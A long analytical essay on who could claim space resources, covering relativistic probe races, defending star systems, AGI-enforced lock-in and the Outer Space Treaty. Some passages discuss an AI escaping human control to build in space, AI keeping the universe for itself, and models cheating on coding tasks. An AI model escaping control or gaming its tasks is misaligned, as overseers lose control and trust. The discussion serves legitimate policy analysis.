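Light covers a distance *D* in a time *D*/*c*, and a probe takes *D*/*v*. A rival hoping to get there first could wait at most the difference, *D*(1/*v* − 1/*c*), before launching. For a probe at 99 per cent of light speed, this is about 1 per cent of the time light takes. That is about 15 days for the nearest star beyond the Sun, 4.2 light-years away, ten years for a star 1,000 light-years away, and about 25,000 years for the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. A probe at 99.9 per cent of light speed needs three and a half times as much energy as one at 99 per cent, which a rival with a solar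 swarm could easily supply.

The nearest stars would therefore be out of a rival's reach almost at once, while most of the galaxy would stay open to a competitor who developed faster probes within a few decades or centuries. At very large distances, the expansion of the universe again prevents rivals from catching up. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a group that flees towards the edge of the reachable universe so fast that, by the time the authorities learn which way it went, nothing they send can catch it.

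They point out that a dominant group wanting to prevent such escapes would have to reach the other galaxies first and leave "police probes" there. It might do this even if it had no use for the galaxies. Fear of someone else's launch could start the expansion, just as fear of a rival's growth could start a war on Earth.

### Holding a star against attack

The first allocation of star systems matters more if they are defence-dominant, meaning that owners can hold them against latecomers who try to take them by force. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers two ways the systems might be allocated. Under a rule of finders keepers, the lasting owners would be whoever was most powerful when settlement began. If governments auctioned the systems, the lasting owners would be whoever was richest at the time. Owners might later sell or give away some of their systems,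 but the starting distribution would still strongly influence the final one.

The case for defence dominance comes from distance. An attacker has roughly three options, which are beams, projectiles and ships that stop and land.

A laser beam gives no warning and loses little energy in empty space. If an attacker could focus the Sun's whole output on a planet like Earth, the beam would deliver enough energy to blow the planet apart in about a week. But the attacker has to aim using old information. An attacker in Andromeda would see where its target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that had changed course slightly at random could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

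Projectiles can steer as they approach, but the light from their launch reaches the defender first. The formula for overtaking a probe also gives the defender's warning time. A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender could use a laser to blind its sensors or push it slightly off course, which would take far less energy than launching the projectile.

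A fleet trying to occupy a settled star system would have to brake with its engines pointing toward the inhabitants, which would make it hard to surprise them. It would then face the resources of an established economy with only what it had carried.

The case for defence is strongest between galaxies. Between neighbouring stars 4.2 light-years apart, the attacker's information is only about eight years out of date, and a projectile at 90 per cent of light speed gives less than six months' warning. Defence may still take fewer resources than attack at that range, but by a much smaller margin. A swarm of collectors around a star gathers energy efficiently but is a very easy target, so a cautious owner might have to scatter its industry and accept lower output.

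A new settlement would at first lack telescopes, lasers and spare habitats, so a second probe arriving soon after the first might destroy it. If building them took decades, two groups that reached a star within a few years of each other could fight over it on nearly equal terms. Ownership would become permanent only after one group had won that fight, or if one had a long enough lead to prevent it.

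No one can rule out weapons that have not been thought of yet, either. Forethought's essay concedes that every period of defence dominance so far has ended. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. MacAskill replies that technology might one day reach maturity, with nothing important left to invent and defenders still ahead, but it is hard to see how an owner could be sure that point had come. Some military theorists think that the side that strikes first has the advantage in Earth orbit, where distances are short and satellites follow regular paths.

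An attack could also come as a message. MacAskill imagines probes that build a radio telescope on arrival and wait for further instructions from home. A rival who could forge those instructions could take the star system without fighting. Good cryptography might prevent this, but it would have to remain secure for as long as the settlement accepted instructions by radio.

### Whether the settlers would keep their purposes

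Until now, even the most secure rulers have died, and their successors have usually wanted something different. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would remove this limit. Institutions run by AGI could preserve a detailed set of values exactly and pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

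MacAskill describes how a government that dominates the world might make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then put this AGI in charge of the robot police and army, and have it stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties. The government would keep copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. Because the working copies would change as they learned, it would periodically load an original to check that their goals hadn't shifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

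Two countries could make a treaty binding in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do. They would need far better methods than exist today for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, and a reliable way to give an AI the intended goals. If the training went slightly wrong, the checks would preserve the mistake because the original copy would have it too.

Immortality and control over the next generation could have a similar effect without a written constitution. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine that Stalin could have copied his mind and given the copies every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. A less brutal society might design its descendants, most of them digital, to agree with it. It would then lose whatever moral progress comes from young people rejecting their parents' views.

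Permanence could come in stages. A government that could secure its rule for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks it is already possible, and that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be. That figure is his own judgement, not the result of a model.

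Settlers around other stars could escape this kind of control unless their founders installed it before departure. A government on Earth would wait 2,000 years for a reply from a star 1,000 light-years away, so it could not supervise what happens there. Over such periods, the settlers might develop very different values. If a company sent out a thousand probes, the settlements they founded could all become independent of it. That would not help the countries that the company had beaten to those stars, because the settlers would still hold them.

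In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that lock-in could last forever, because even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. That limits how far any lock-in could spread and how long it could go unchallenged. But it hardly weakens the premise that claims would last, since a billion years is far longer than complex animals have existed on Earth.

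### Burning the cosmic commons

Competition could determine what the settlers value, even if nobody planned it. In Hanson's model, selection favours the fastest colonists. The model predicts where they would settle, how long they would stay, how many seeds they would launch and how fast. They would consume each star system's resources to reach the next one sooner, which Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons.

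Hanson (2008) compares space colonists to living things in nature. Genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on larger scales, so biologists can predict behaviour from competition alone. Colonists who remained strongly coordinated would be much harder to predict.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's result depends on colonists spreading in short hops over many generations, with selection acting on each. Probes launched straight to distant galaxies would need only two or three generations. The most wasteful strategy would then have little chance to win out, and the founders could keep more control.

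*Space races*, a later paper by Sandberg, concedes that the earlier plan did not aim for the highest speed, so competition within a civilisation might push it towards other strategies. *Relativistic Colonization* argues for a pattern of settlement closer to Hanson's than to direct launches. If a colony halfway to a distant galaxy could prepare and launch a faster probe before the one from Earth passed, short hops would again be worthwhile.

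How much would rivals burn? Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term future, uses a simple contest to show that it could be a great deal. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Player A spends an amount *a* on the race and player B spends *b*. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort, so A ends up with

(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

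A does best when spending slightly more would gain it exactly the extra amount spent, which happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The players are in the same position, so *a* equals *b*, and the condition becomes 1/(4*a*) = 1. Each player therefore spends 0.25, half of what it owns. They split the new galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without a race, they would have had 1 each.

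The contest uses up a quarter of the two galaxies combined, but this share depends on the size of the prize. If the players were competing for 100 galaxies, each would use up its whole half of the first galaxy, but the contest would destroy only about 1 per cent of the total. The waste would stay large only if the winners used most of each new galaxy to compete for the next, as Hanson's colonists do.

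The contest also depends on more spending always winning a larger share. Critics of Dai's view think this stops at very high speeds, and the energy calculation supports them. Suppose the sender of 10 billion one-kilogram probes used a full year of the Sun's output instead of 15 seconds. Ignoring dust and the expansion of space, the probes would fall less than two minutes behind a beam of light over a billion light-years, so spending more could hardly make them arrive sooner. But dust would destroy probes at that speed, so dust would limit the race long before energy did.

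Dai replies that competitors could spend the extra resources on more ships or on warships. He also thinks a player who can credibly threaten to waste everything has an advantage over one who cannot, even if they reach a deal and nobody carries out the threat. This second point is harder to answer with physics. The race for speed probably wouldn't consume much of the universe, but the most reckless player could still get the largest share by threatening to fight.

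### Harms that spread from one system to another

Secure ownership would make it harder to stop the owner of a star system from doing something dangerous there, because no one could easily take the system away. Stone worries about dangers that could spread from a single system through the whole galaxy, an idea that has become known as the vulnerable universe hypothesis.

Stone discusses four dangers that might be able to destroy a galactic civilisation. A very high-energy experiment might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Someone might release hostile self-replicating spacecraft, which could grow powerful in uninhabited systems before attacking. A very persuasive and destructive idea might spread from one civilisation to the next. Faster-than-light travel, if possible, would leave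 defenders no warning of an attack. Stone suspects that at least half of such dangers remain undiscovered. Depending on the day, he puts the chance that they are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent.

Spreading out protects people from local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but it raises the risk of vacuum decay, because every independent system is another place where it could start. Suppose each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering vacuum decay in any century. With 100 billion settled systems, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10 per cent per century, and the civilisation would survive for about a thousand years on average.

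The calculation holds only if settlements are numerous, powerful enough to cause the disaster, and independent enough that some of them will. Stone thinks the last condition is the weakest, because advanced civilisations might all come to agree that they should not risk destroying everything, or might all run the same AI. He also considers a limit on how much energy any one settlement may control, but someone would have to enforce it across the galaxy.

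The physics is uncertain enough that the risk might be zero. If the risk is real, an unplanned expansion might fail to last, and the founders would have a strong reason to give every settlement permanent rules before its settlers left. Trying to prevent the disaster would then create the kind of lock-in that proponents of the original argument fear.

### Whether property would survive

So far "ownership" has meant de facto control. *On owning galaxies*, which criticises hopes of exchanging AI shares for galaxies, also gives reasons to doubt that property rights would survive. Its author asks why a superintelligent AI would hand the universe to the less capable species that built it if it could keep the universe for its own purposes. Even if people stayed in charge, the few who controlled the AI would have little reason to honour everyone else's shares.

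A reply in the essay's comments agrees that nobody gets anything if the AI has goals of its own, but argues that property surviving is one of several possibilities. AI companies now train their systems to follow a written specification, which requires them to serve users well, obey national law and defer to the company in certain matters. If this approach succeeded with superintelligence, the new order would develop from the existing one. The people in charge would be rich and would want their money to keep its value, and there would be little time to replace the economic system before AI had transformed everything else. A chief executive who wanted to rewrite the specification in secret would need help from staff, some of whom would object or report it.

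Other commenters were not persuaded. Some pointed out that current models still cheat on programming tasks despite their specifications, which suggests that training has not made them care about the rules. One thought a whole company might turn its AI against the rest of the world even if no single executive could. Another said that new elites have historically displaced old ones, as when barbarian lords replaced Roman patricians and industrialists replaced the landed aristocracy.

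The reply makes it plausible that bank accounts and company shares would keep their value for some years, but it is much less convincing about galaxies. For a share bought today to give someone a galaxy, courts and governments would have to survive the transition, accept that the share covers resources nobody had reached when it was issued, and send machines that would enforce this millions of years later. If any of these steps failed, the shareholder would get nothing. Whoever had sent the probes would still control the galaxy, so it would not be open to everyone else. The objection therefore counts against buying AI shares as a way to own the stars, but it hardly weakens the fear of an early grab.

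### Which acts people could still undo

Some acts in space are much easier to reverse than others. The ranking below starts with the easiest and separates what the person or group responsible could do from what everyone else could do.

| Act | How those responsible could undo it | How others could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claim on paper | Withdraw it | Refuse to recognise it |
| Mine | Close it or transfer it | Tax, sanction or seize it, or mine elsewhere |
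| Swarm of solar collectors | Dismantle it or share its output | Build a rival swarm or use force, while it is still small |
| Launched probe | Send a stop signal, if it will obey | Reach the destination first with a faster probe |
| Settled star system | Persuade or command the settlers | Buy it, or fight a war that might cost more than it is worth |

A claim on paper is easy to ignore, although that may change as people build on it. A mine permanently uses up some ore, but the solar system has plenty more, and the law can still reach the owner's staff, bank accounts and customers on Earth. With a swarm, timing matters most. By Stone's figures for what catching up would take, a decade's delay could turn a problem for several governments into one that none of them could solve.

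The largest increase in how hard a claim is to reverse comes between building a swarm and launching a probe. Other countries can threaten, bargain with or attack a swarm's owner for as long as the owner also depends on Earth. A probe carries everything it needs, and punishing its sender does not bring it back. If its target is one of the nearest stars, rivals may have only days to send something faster. A settled system is even harder to recover once its inhabitants have built defences, although they can still change their minds, while a probe in flight can change its mission only if its designers allowed for it.

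The probe's design can therefore change its place in the ranking. A probe that lands, builds a receiver and waits for permission before copying itself is much easier to reverse than one that starts copying at once, because its sender could decide against settlement even after it had arrived. Other countries would have to trust the sender to do so, or inspect the probe before launch, while they still could.

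## What the Outer Space Treaty forbids and what it leaves open

No country has a legal right to inspect another country's probe before launch. The Outer Space Treaty only requires states to consider requests to observe the flight of one another's spacecraft. States must, however, open their equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors who give notice and offer the same access in return. A government worried about a rival's plans would have to base its case on more general rules.

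The treaty binds only the states that join it. Pershing, in *Interpreting the Outer Space Treaty's Non-Appropriation Principle* (2019), counted 107 of them, including all the major space powers. The Secure World Foundation (2025), a space policy non-profit, counted 116, and the encyclopedia article *Outer Space Treaty* gave 118 in March 2026. By the foundation's count, 18 members of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, where states negotiate new rules, had not joined the treaty.

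### Five articles

Article I makes outer space free for all states to explore and use on a basis of equality, with free access to every area of a celestial body. It also requires that exploration and use be for the benefit and in the interests of all countries, whatever their level of economic or scientific development. The article leaves open how large the benefit must be, what form it should take and who decides whether a state has provided enough. A mining country could argue that cheaper minerals and new scientific knowledge are sufficient. A country without rockets could reply that equal freedom is worth little if only two or three powers can use it.

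Article II, the non-appropriation principle, forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use ...". On Earth, a state could once acquire unclaimed land by occupying and governing it. Article II prevents this in space, so a country could run a lunar base for a century without gaining title to the ground.

Most space lawyers think the article also rules out private ownership of land in space, though some people argue that it doesn't because it mentions only national appropriation. Private title depends on a state whose courts will enforce it, and a state that recognised its own company's title to a crater would arguably be appropriating the crater indirectly. The same objection applies to the land-claim legislation that the Space Settlement Institute wants.

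Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a public agency or a private body carries them out, and requires the "appropriate" state to authorise private activities and keep supervising them. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had proposed in 1962 that only states should operate in space, and the United States, which wanted room for business. The government in the opening hypothetical, which taxes the lunar company but does not want to interfere, would break the treaty if it stopped supervising the company. The treaty is less clear about which of the company's activities the government must forbid. It also does not define the appropriate state, and a company with American owners, an office in Luxembourg and a launch site in New Zealand has at least three candidates.

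Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over the object and its crew, and landing on a celestial body does not change who owns the object. A lunar base is therefore a little like a ship on the high seas, which is subject to its flag state's law but gives that state no title to the water. But a base stays in place, and while it stands nobody else can lawfully remove it or build on the same spot, so the article protects de facto control of a place that no state may own.

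Article IX requires states to act with due regard to the corresponding interests of the other parties. A state with reason to believe that its own plans, or those of its nationals, could interfere harmfully with others' peaceful activities must consult them before going ahead. A state that fears such interference can ask for consultation. The consultation does not have to end in agreement. The treaty does not define harmful interference or name a court to rule on it, so the state planning the activity is the first to judge whether it could cause such interference.

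### Whether anyone can own what they mine

Cheney (2020), in *Sovereignty, Jurisdiction, and Property in Outer Space*, finds a central ambiguity in the treaty. Article I gives states the freedom to use space, but nobody can use ice or metal without taking it, and Article II may forbid the taking. Cheney fears that if the treaty made all such resources inaccessible, states would be more likely to abandon it than to forgo the resources.

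People who think mining is lawful rely on the treaty's freedom to "use" outer space. They argue that use must include consumption, as when astronauts melt lunar ice and drink it, because otherwise the freedom would cover little more than visiting and looking. On this reading, Article II bars claims to places but not to the material people remove from them. Similarly, no state owns the high seas, but a fishing crew owns its catch.

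States have also acted as owners of what they brought home. Apollo astronauts returned 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, which the US government stores, lends and gives away. China keeps the roughly 3.5 kilograms from its two lunar sample missions on similar terms. In 2003 a federal court in Florida decided who owned a lunar rock that the United States had given to Honduras and that an American had later bought from a retired Honduran officer. The court treated the rock much like any other property stolen from Honduras.

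Opponents reply that Article II lists use among the forbidden means of appropriation, so using a thing cannot make it the user's property. They argue that banning the appropriation of an asteroid would protect very little if anyone could carry off its material, since an asteroid consists entirely of that material. They also object to the comparison with fishing, because fish breed and the ice in a lunar crater does not come back on any useful timescale. Article I separately protects the freedom of scientific investigation, so governments that accepted the removal of a few hundred kilograms of Moon rock for research did not necessarily agree to industrial mining for profit.

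Pershing argues that customary international law has moved from the second view towards the first. Such law forms when states follow a general and consistent practice and accept it as law. She thinks that in the 1960s states understood the principle to cover nearly all material in space, including anything that someone might extract. They feared that the United States or the Soviet Union would acquire rights to places from which it could launch nuclear weapons. Since then, the conduct of states, national laws and legal scholarship have arguably created an exception in customary law for extracted resources. Pershing expects economic pressure to bring a second shift, towards private ownership of resources still in the ground, and she would like states to agree on a system before that happens.

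Article VI of the treaty explicitly refers to non-governmental entities, and the American telephone company AT&T had already put up a communications satellite in 1962. This casts doubt on Pershing's claim that the treaty does not mention private companies because its drafters had no reason to expect them in space.

A more serious difficulty is that not all states accept the new practice. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, which Pershing cites, the International Court of Justice held that a customary rule survives contrary conduct if states generally treat that conduct as a breach. Other states' reactions to mining laws therefore matter as much as the laws themselves. Russia has protested, but many other governments have said little or endorsed the American reading. The court has also given particular weight to states whose interests a rule specially affects. Countries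 able to mine can claim to be specially affected, but so could countries that would find the best deposits already taken.

A company that extracted a moderate amount of ice or metal today would probably own it under international law. Past practice supports ownership less strongly as the amount grows, because nobody has yet mined anything in space on an industrial scale. Past practice does not support owning a deposit before digging it up.

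### Four national laws

Without waiting for an international answer, the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have each passed a law that lets companies own the material they extract.

| Country | Year | Who can use the law | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2015 | US citizens and companies | A right to possess, own, transport, use and sell resources they have obtained |
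| Luxembourg | 2017 | Companies based in Luxembourg that hold a government authorisation | A declaration that space resources can be owned |
| United Arab Emirates | 2019 | Holders of a government permit | Permits to extract, acquire and trade resources, on conditions set by the cabinet |
| Japan | 2021 | Holders of a licence with an approved plan | Ownership of resources that they extract and take into their possession under the plan |

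The American law applies only to resources that someone has already obtained. Congress added that it was not asserting sovereignty over any celestial body, or ownership of one. Critics object that a state cannot give its citizens something it does not own. The United States answers that the law only requires US courts to treat what a citizen has extracted as that citizen's property, without giving away any minerals. It adds that states have always been able to make rules for their own citizens wherever they are. Luxembourg chose bolder wording by declaring, in French, that space resources are open to *appropriation*, the same word that the French text of Article II uses for what it forbids to nations.

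Nelson Mullins' *From Seabed to Space* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes the US framework as well established and says companies are building real businesses within it, although the international questions remain unresolved. Even at home, part of the framework is unfinished. The 2015 law made mining subject to federal authorisation and supervision, as Article VI requires, but named no agency to provide them. The programme of a UN meeting in April 2026, UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026), includes an American event on how the country "proposes to authorize" new commercial activities in space. (UNOOSA is the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs.)

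These laws also leave the most likely dispute unsettled. If an American and a Chinese company both want the ice in one crater, US law gives the American company ownership of the ice it has already collected, but no right to the crater. Chinese engineers on the Moon would also have little reason to obey a US court order. Cheney concludes that states could build a working system of property rights within the treaty, but only by cooperating. He thinks the alternative is the anarchy that Article II was meant to prevent.

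### The Artemis Accords and safety zones

The United States has gathered support for its reading through the Artemis Accords, which it launched with seven other countries in 2020. *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some extraction does.

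The accords also provide for safety zones, areas around a base or mine where another country's operations could cause harmful interference. The country that declares a zone should announce it, explain its size on scientific and engineering grounds, and end it when the operation ends. Other signatories agree to coordinate with that country before working inside the zone. Supporters regard this as a practical way to carry out Article IX. A lander's exhaust can throw dust and gravel a long way across the lunar surface, so some warning is useful.

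Critics suspect that a safety zone could become territory in practice. The signatories promise to respect free access, but a mine might run for fifty years, and its zone would last just as long. In 2016 Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski described how a country could control a site without a safety zone. A few peaks near the Moon's poles receive almost constant sunlight, and together they cover only about one square kilometre. A country could place a delicate solar telescope on one of them and ask everyone else to stay away so as not to disturb the research. It would then control one of the most valuable sites on the Moon for as long as the telescope worked, without claiming to own it.

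Safety zones would help a first mover most where good sites are few. Even there, they would hardly stop a rival with the trillion-dollar budget that Stone and colleagues assume. They would be a greater obstacle to small countries that could not afford to build on worse sites.

### China, Russia and the UN talks

Neither China nor Russia has signed the accords. Cheney describes three emerging groups of states. One, led by the United States and Luxembourg, is content with national laws. Another, led by Russia, objects that such laws are unilateral. The third looks to the Moon Agreement, a later treaty that few states have joined. In 2020, President Trump signed an order rejecting the idea that space is a global commons. An official of the Russian space agency then compared the policy to past seizures of territory.

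China's position is harder to classify. It favours rule-making at the UN and has sent its own proposals to the committee's working group on space resources. UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* lists them beside Russia's. But China also collects lunar material and plans a lunar base with Russia, so it has an interest in being able to use what it finds. A complete ban on extraction would constrain China almost as much as the United States.

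The working group has a mandate to produce a set of recommended principles by 2027. The principles would then go to the committee for approval by consensus, and possibly to the General Assembly for adoption. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), sorted the proposals by how much support they had. There seemed to be broad agreement on the general subjects of peaceful use, safety, free access, sharing of information and state responsibility for companies. But the text under these headings was still full of brackets, which mark wording that states have not settled.

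Freeland and Ahmed found no common understanding on the matters most likely to limit a first mover. These included the statement that extraction is not inherently appropriation, the right to declare safety zones, and a duty to avoid depleting an area's resources or destroying a celestial body. Sharing the benefits of mining and creating an international body to license it appeared only as possible subjects for later work. One state, which the draft does not name, proposed that states consider creating a body to ensure compliance. The extraction clause still had no common understanding in October 2025, according to *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a submission from the observer organisation Space Renaissance International.

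The latest text is a consolidated draft from September 2026. Ünüvar (2026) writes in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that Freeland produced it by selecting, combining or removing earlier alternatives. States can still change the draft, and the group planned up to six meetings between September 2026 and April 2027, when the Legal Subcommittee of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) next meets. Ünüvar, a law lecturer who also advises an observer organisation at the talks, thinks the principles may become the foundations of international law on space resources.

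That would take a long time, because the principles will not be binding. In *Space Resource Activities in the UN* (2025), the Moscow legal scholars Vylegzhanin and Muntian call an earlier draft a compromise that could win wide support without removing the basic disagreements over private ownership, safety zones and the sharing of benefits. The United States does not want a binding text to follow. Its delegate told the subcommittee in April 2026 that the current legal framework was effective and that states did not need further binding agreements on the fundamental issues, according to the United Nations transcript *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Freeland told the subcommittee the same week that his group was aiming for consensus by 2027, according to another United Nations transcript. If the forecasts behind the argument for early agreement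 are right, a non-binding text in 2027 would be a slow start.

### An asteroid mined until nothing is left

Suppose a company finds a small metal-rich asteroid and processes all of it over ten years. Under Article VI, its home state must authorise and supervise the work. Article II determines whether the state can lawfully authorise it.

If each tonne becomes the company's property when it leaves the asteroid, the company can remove every tonne and own everything the asteroid contained without ever having owned the asteroid. The company's lawyer would say that no step differs from the one before, while a lawyer for a complaining state would say that removing the last tonne completes the appropriation of a celestial body by means of use. The treaty sets no threshold at which extraction becomes appropriation, and past practice is of little help. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back about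 120 grams from Bennu, an asteroid of more than 70 million tonnes, or less than two-trillionths of its mass.

The company might also argue that its asteroid is too small to be a celestial body, a term the treaty does not define. Cheney warns against proposals to sort bodies into categories or exempt those below a certain size from Article II. Small asteroids vastly outnumber large ones, so even a modest size limit would exempt most asteroids in the solar system.

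A related argument is that a miner who captures a whole object in space owns it. In 2023 NASA gave the company TransAstra a contract for an inflatable device that could envelop such an object. *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* connects this to the right of capture, a legal rule that lets a person gain ownership of certain things, such as oil or wild animals, by taking control of them. The analogy fits a boulder enclosed in such a device, but the rule developed in national law for places where a state already had authority to decide who could own things, and Article II denies states that authority in space.

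Using up an entire asteroid would require consultation under Article IX if another country had a spacecraft there or was planning to send one. The article also forbids harmful contamination, but using up an asteroid is not obviously contamination. The UN working group's July 2025 draft would have gone further by asking states to restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable. An asteroid that no longer exists can't be restored, so lawyers could reasonably argue either that this duty forbids using one up or that restoration has become impracticable and so is not required.

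None of these rules addresses the combined effect of many lawful acts. A company with a good claim to one small asteroid could go on to claim ten thousand more. Article I offers the best legal objection, because a state whose company was about to take most of the accessible metal could hardly argue that it was acting in the interests of all countries on a basis of equality. But that article is the vaguest of the five, and nobody has used it to limit how much one country may take.

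### A swarm that takes the Sun's light

A swarm of solar collectors raises a different problem because it need not touch a celestial body. The owner could build the collectors from material it had the right to use and put them in orbit around the Sun, where they would capture a large share of its output.

The Sun is a celestial body in the ordinary sense of the words, so no state may appropriate it. But every satellite with solar panels collects sunlight, and no government has ever complained. The UN working group's bracketed definition of space resources would exclude solar energy and orbits, so the group's principles might not apply to the largest source of energy in the solar system, even if states adopted all of them.

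The orbits provide a better argument, because a dense swarm leaves less room for anyone else's swarm. States have had a similar dispute over the geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above one point on the equator. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of that orbit above their territory. Other states rejected the claim, mainly because Article II forbids it. They continued to station satellites there for decades at a time, under an international system for coordinating positions and radio frequencies, and did not regard this as appropriation. The precedent favours the owner of the swarm, who could keep millions of collectors in place indefinitely as long as the owner's government claimed no title to the orbits. Article VIII would forbid anyone else to move them.

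Other countries would have to rely mainly on Article IX. If the swarm shaded collectors that a rival had already built, the government responsible for the swarm would have had a duty to consult first, and the rival would have a good complaint. A country that only hoped to build collectors one day would have a weaker complaint. It could still argue that its corresponding interests deserve due regard, and the working group's July 2025 draft supports that argument by extending due regard to states that cannot yet mine but may wish to later. After consultations, however, the swarm's owner could carry on building.

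The legal position changes if the swarm affects Earth. Collectors that captured a tenth of the Sun's light evenly in all directions would also take a tenth of the daylight that reaches Earth. They would re-emit the energy as heat, so the planet might not cool much, but crops cannot use infrared radiation for photosynthesis. The environmental rule in Article IX does not clearly cover the lost daylight, because it concerns harm from bringing extraterrestrial matter to Earth. Article VII makes launching states liable for damage that their objects cause on Earth, but its drafters were thinking of falling debris, and lawyers would argue over whether a failed harvest counts. The swarm's owner could avoid the dispute by leaving a gap for Earth's light.

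### A probe that settles another star

The 1967 treaty applies to outer space and celestial bodies at any distance, whereas the Moon Agreement covers only the solar system. Read literally, Article II therefore bars every state from owning a planet around another star or a whole galaxy. A government that announced such a claim would be breaking the law, but the sender of a probe would not need to announce one.

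Article VI requires a government to keep supervising what its companies do in space, but its orders to a probe around another star would arrive years or centuries too late. Some lawyers might therefore conclude that no state can lawfully authorise such a mission, while others might accept rules built into the probe as a form of supervision. Forethought's proposed AI "nightwatchman" could serve this purpose, although its designers would have to settle the rules before departure.

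Article VIII becomes even harder to apply once the probe starts copying itself. The registering state keeps jurisdiction over an object it launched, including one landed or constructed on a celestial body. The copies are made of local rock and were never launched from Earth. If the article doesn't cover them, no state has jurisdiction over them. If it does, one country's jurisdiction grows with every copy until it covers all the machinery in the star system, which is hard to distinguish from the sovereignty that Article II forbids. States have not settled this question even for equipment that people might build on the Moon. The July 2025 draft lists the registration of objects made in space from space resources as a subject for later work.

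The settlers could also declare independence. A new state around another star would not be a party to the treaty, but customary international law usually binds new states without their consent, so Article II might still apply. However, the article was designed to stop countries on Earth from claiming territory elsewhere, and it is doubtful whether it could forbid people to govern the only place they had ever lived.

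The treaty can therefore affect interstellar settlement only before launch, when a government can refuse authorisation and other states can ask for consultation. Those other states would find it hard to show harmful interference, however, because they have no activities at the destination star.

### An AI system with no state behind it

In the last case, an AI system escapes human control, acquires rockets and begins building in space for its own purposes. All the duties described so far fall on states. Article VI extends them to private organizations by connecting each one to a state, but an escaped AI no longer has that connection. No major legal system currently treats an AI as a person that could owe duties under a treaty or own property.

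Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is liable for damage to other parties caused by an object launched from its territory or facility, even if it did not approve the launch. If an AI launched rockets from a spaceport in Texas, the United States would probably have to pay for the damage they did. Liability for damage is much narrower than responsibility for everything the AI does afterward, however, because an act such as taking control of a thousand unclaimed asteroids damages nobody's property.

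A state would also be responsible under Article VI if the AI's actions counted as "national activities". One view is that they would, because a company under that state's supervision built the system and let it escape. The other is that a state answers only for people and organisations it can authorise. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state does not usually answer for private conduct that it neither directed nor adopted, although it may be at fault for failing to take reasonable care. Lawyers already disagree about how much stricter Article VI is than this rule when the private actor is an ordinary company.

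The link to a state would weaken further once the AI had factories in space. Machines made there from asteroid metal would have no launch site on Earth and no state of registry, so Articles VII and VIII might not apply to them.

Article II forbids national appropriation, which an AI without a nation cannot commit. The AI would still gain no title, because no state would have to recognise one, and other countries could probably disable its machines without violating any right of the AI's. Any hardware it had stolen would still belong to the original owners. But the law would not give governments the means to act against the AI, which could do without legal recognition as long as it kept de facto control.

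A state could also abuse this gap to take the solar system's resources without the responsibility, by claiming that a system it still controlled had escaped. Other states would then have to prove who was in control by watching machines they had no right to inspect before launch.

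## Whether rules agreed now would still bind a far stronger actor

Even where the Outer Space Treaty forbids something, other states need a way to make a first mover obey. The most likely first movers are the United States and China, and both can leave the treaty, block most attempts to enforce it and decline any amendment to it. These powers strongly support the premise that existing law would not prevent an early grab for space resources, but they also count against the premise that new rules could do better. Proponents of new rules therefore have to explain what a rule could achieve when nobody can force the strongest state to follow it.

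### Leaving the treaty

Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets any party withdraw without giving a reason, by written notice that takes effect a year later. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires only three months' notice, but a withdrawing state must describe the extraordinary events that led to its decision.

An American president could probably withdraw from a treaty without Congress. The Georgetown law professor David Koplow points out in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (published by Krepon, 2020) that the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve joining a treaty but does not mention leaving one. Presidents have sometimes withdrawn alone and sometimes involved Congress.

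In Blaze Media's *Trump's space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go*, Lintaro Donovan urges the United States to withdraw from the treaty. He argues that it stops the United States from owning territory in space while failing to restrain China and Russia. If the country left, he argues, the government could lease mining sites as it leases federal land, companies would have secure title, and the country could openly build the weapons its rivals are building. Donovan accepts that other powers might leave too, but he expects the prospect of profit to make them reluctant to fight.

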